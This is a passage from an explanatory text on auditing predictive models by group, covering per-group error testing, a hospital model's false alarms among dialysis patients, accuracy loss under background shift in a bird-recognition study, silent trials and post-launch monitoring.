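| Estimated groups | Outcomes and some real group labels | Training extra software | Groups with no trace in the data |

Global explanations are usually available sooner than results by group because most do not require outcomes. But most explanation methods require running the model on altered records, whereas an evaluator can calculate results by group from a list of predictions, outcomes and group labels. A hospital could therefore test a commercial model on its own past patients even if the supplier refused to explain how it works.

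Explanations can supplement the direct tests by suggesting which groups to test, as when a regional effect plot shows a different curve for one part of the population. They can also help explain a failure after a test has found it. Of the 64 patients whom the hospital's model wrongly flagged, 16 were on dialysis. Dialysis patients were a quarter of the false alarms but only 5 percent of all patients, so someone who read the 64 files would probably notice the pattern. The model's formula would then point to the cause, the 6 points it adds for each recorded admission.

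### What historical data cannot show

Good results on past cases can depend on conditions that later change. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) studied models that recognised water birds on water with 92 percent accuracy. When Mansouri moved the birds to other water backgrounds, accuracy was 93.2 percent, but on land backgrounds it fell to 40.6 percent. The image collection already included some water birds on land, so comparing accuracy by bird and background could have revealed the problem. Without such pictures, an evaluator would have had to edit images or take new ones.

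Editing works here because a water bird is still a water bird on land, so the correct label is known. It would not have helped with the asthma patients, since nobody knows which of them would have died without intensive care. Lenders likewise never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

A trial can fill some of these gaps. In a silent trial, the model scores new cases without staff seeing the scores, and the organisation later compares the model's errors by group. This can reveal changes in the population or in record-keeping before anyone is harmed. Results can change a lot between past and new cases; the bias in Amsterdam's model, for example, reversed during its pilot. However, a silent trial would not have exposed the danger to asthma patients, because doctors would still have sent them to intensive care. To learn what happens when staff rely on the scores, an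 organisation has to let some staff do so, with safeguards, and compare the results with normal practice.

Monitoring has to continue after the trial because the mix of patients can change. Suppose the hospital opens a kidney unit and the share of dialysis patients rises from 5 to 20 percent. Even if the model's error rate in each group stays the same, its overall error rate rises from 12 to almost 16 percent. Li and colleagues cite research showing that software designed to detect unusual images can miss such harmful changes, because each image still looks normal.

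Monitoring by group is slow when the groups are small. If the hospital discharges 250 patients a month and 5 percent are on dialysis, collecting 50 new dialysis cases will take four months, plus another month to see who returns. This delay is unavoidable for failures that begin after launch, but not for those already visible in past records.
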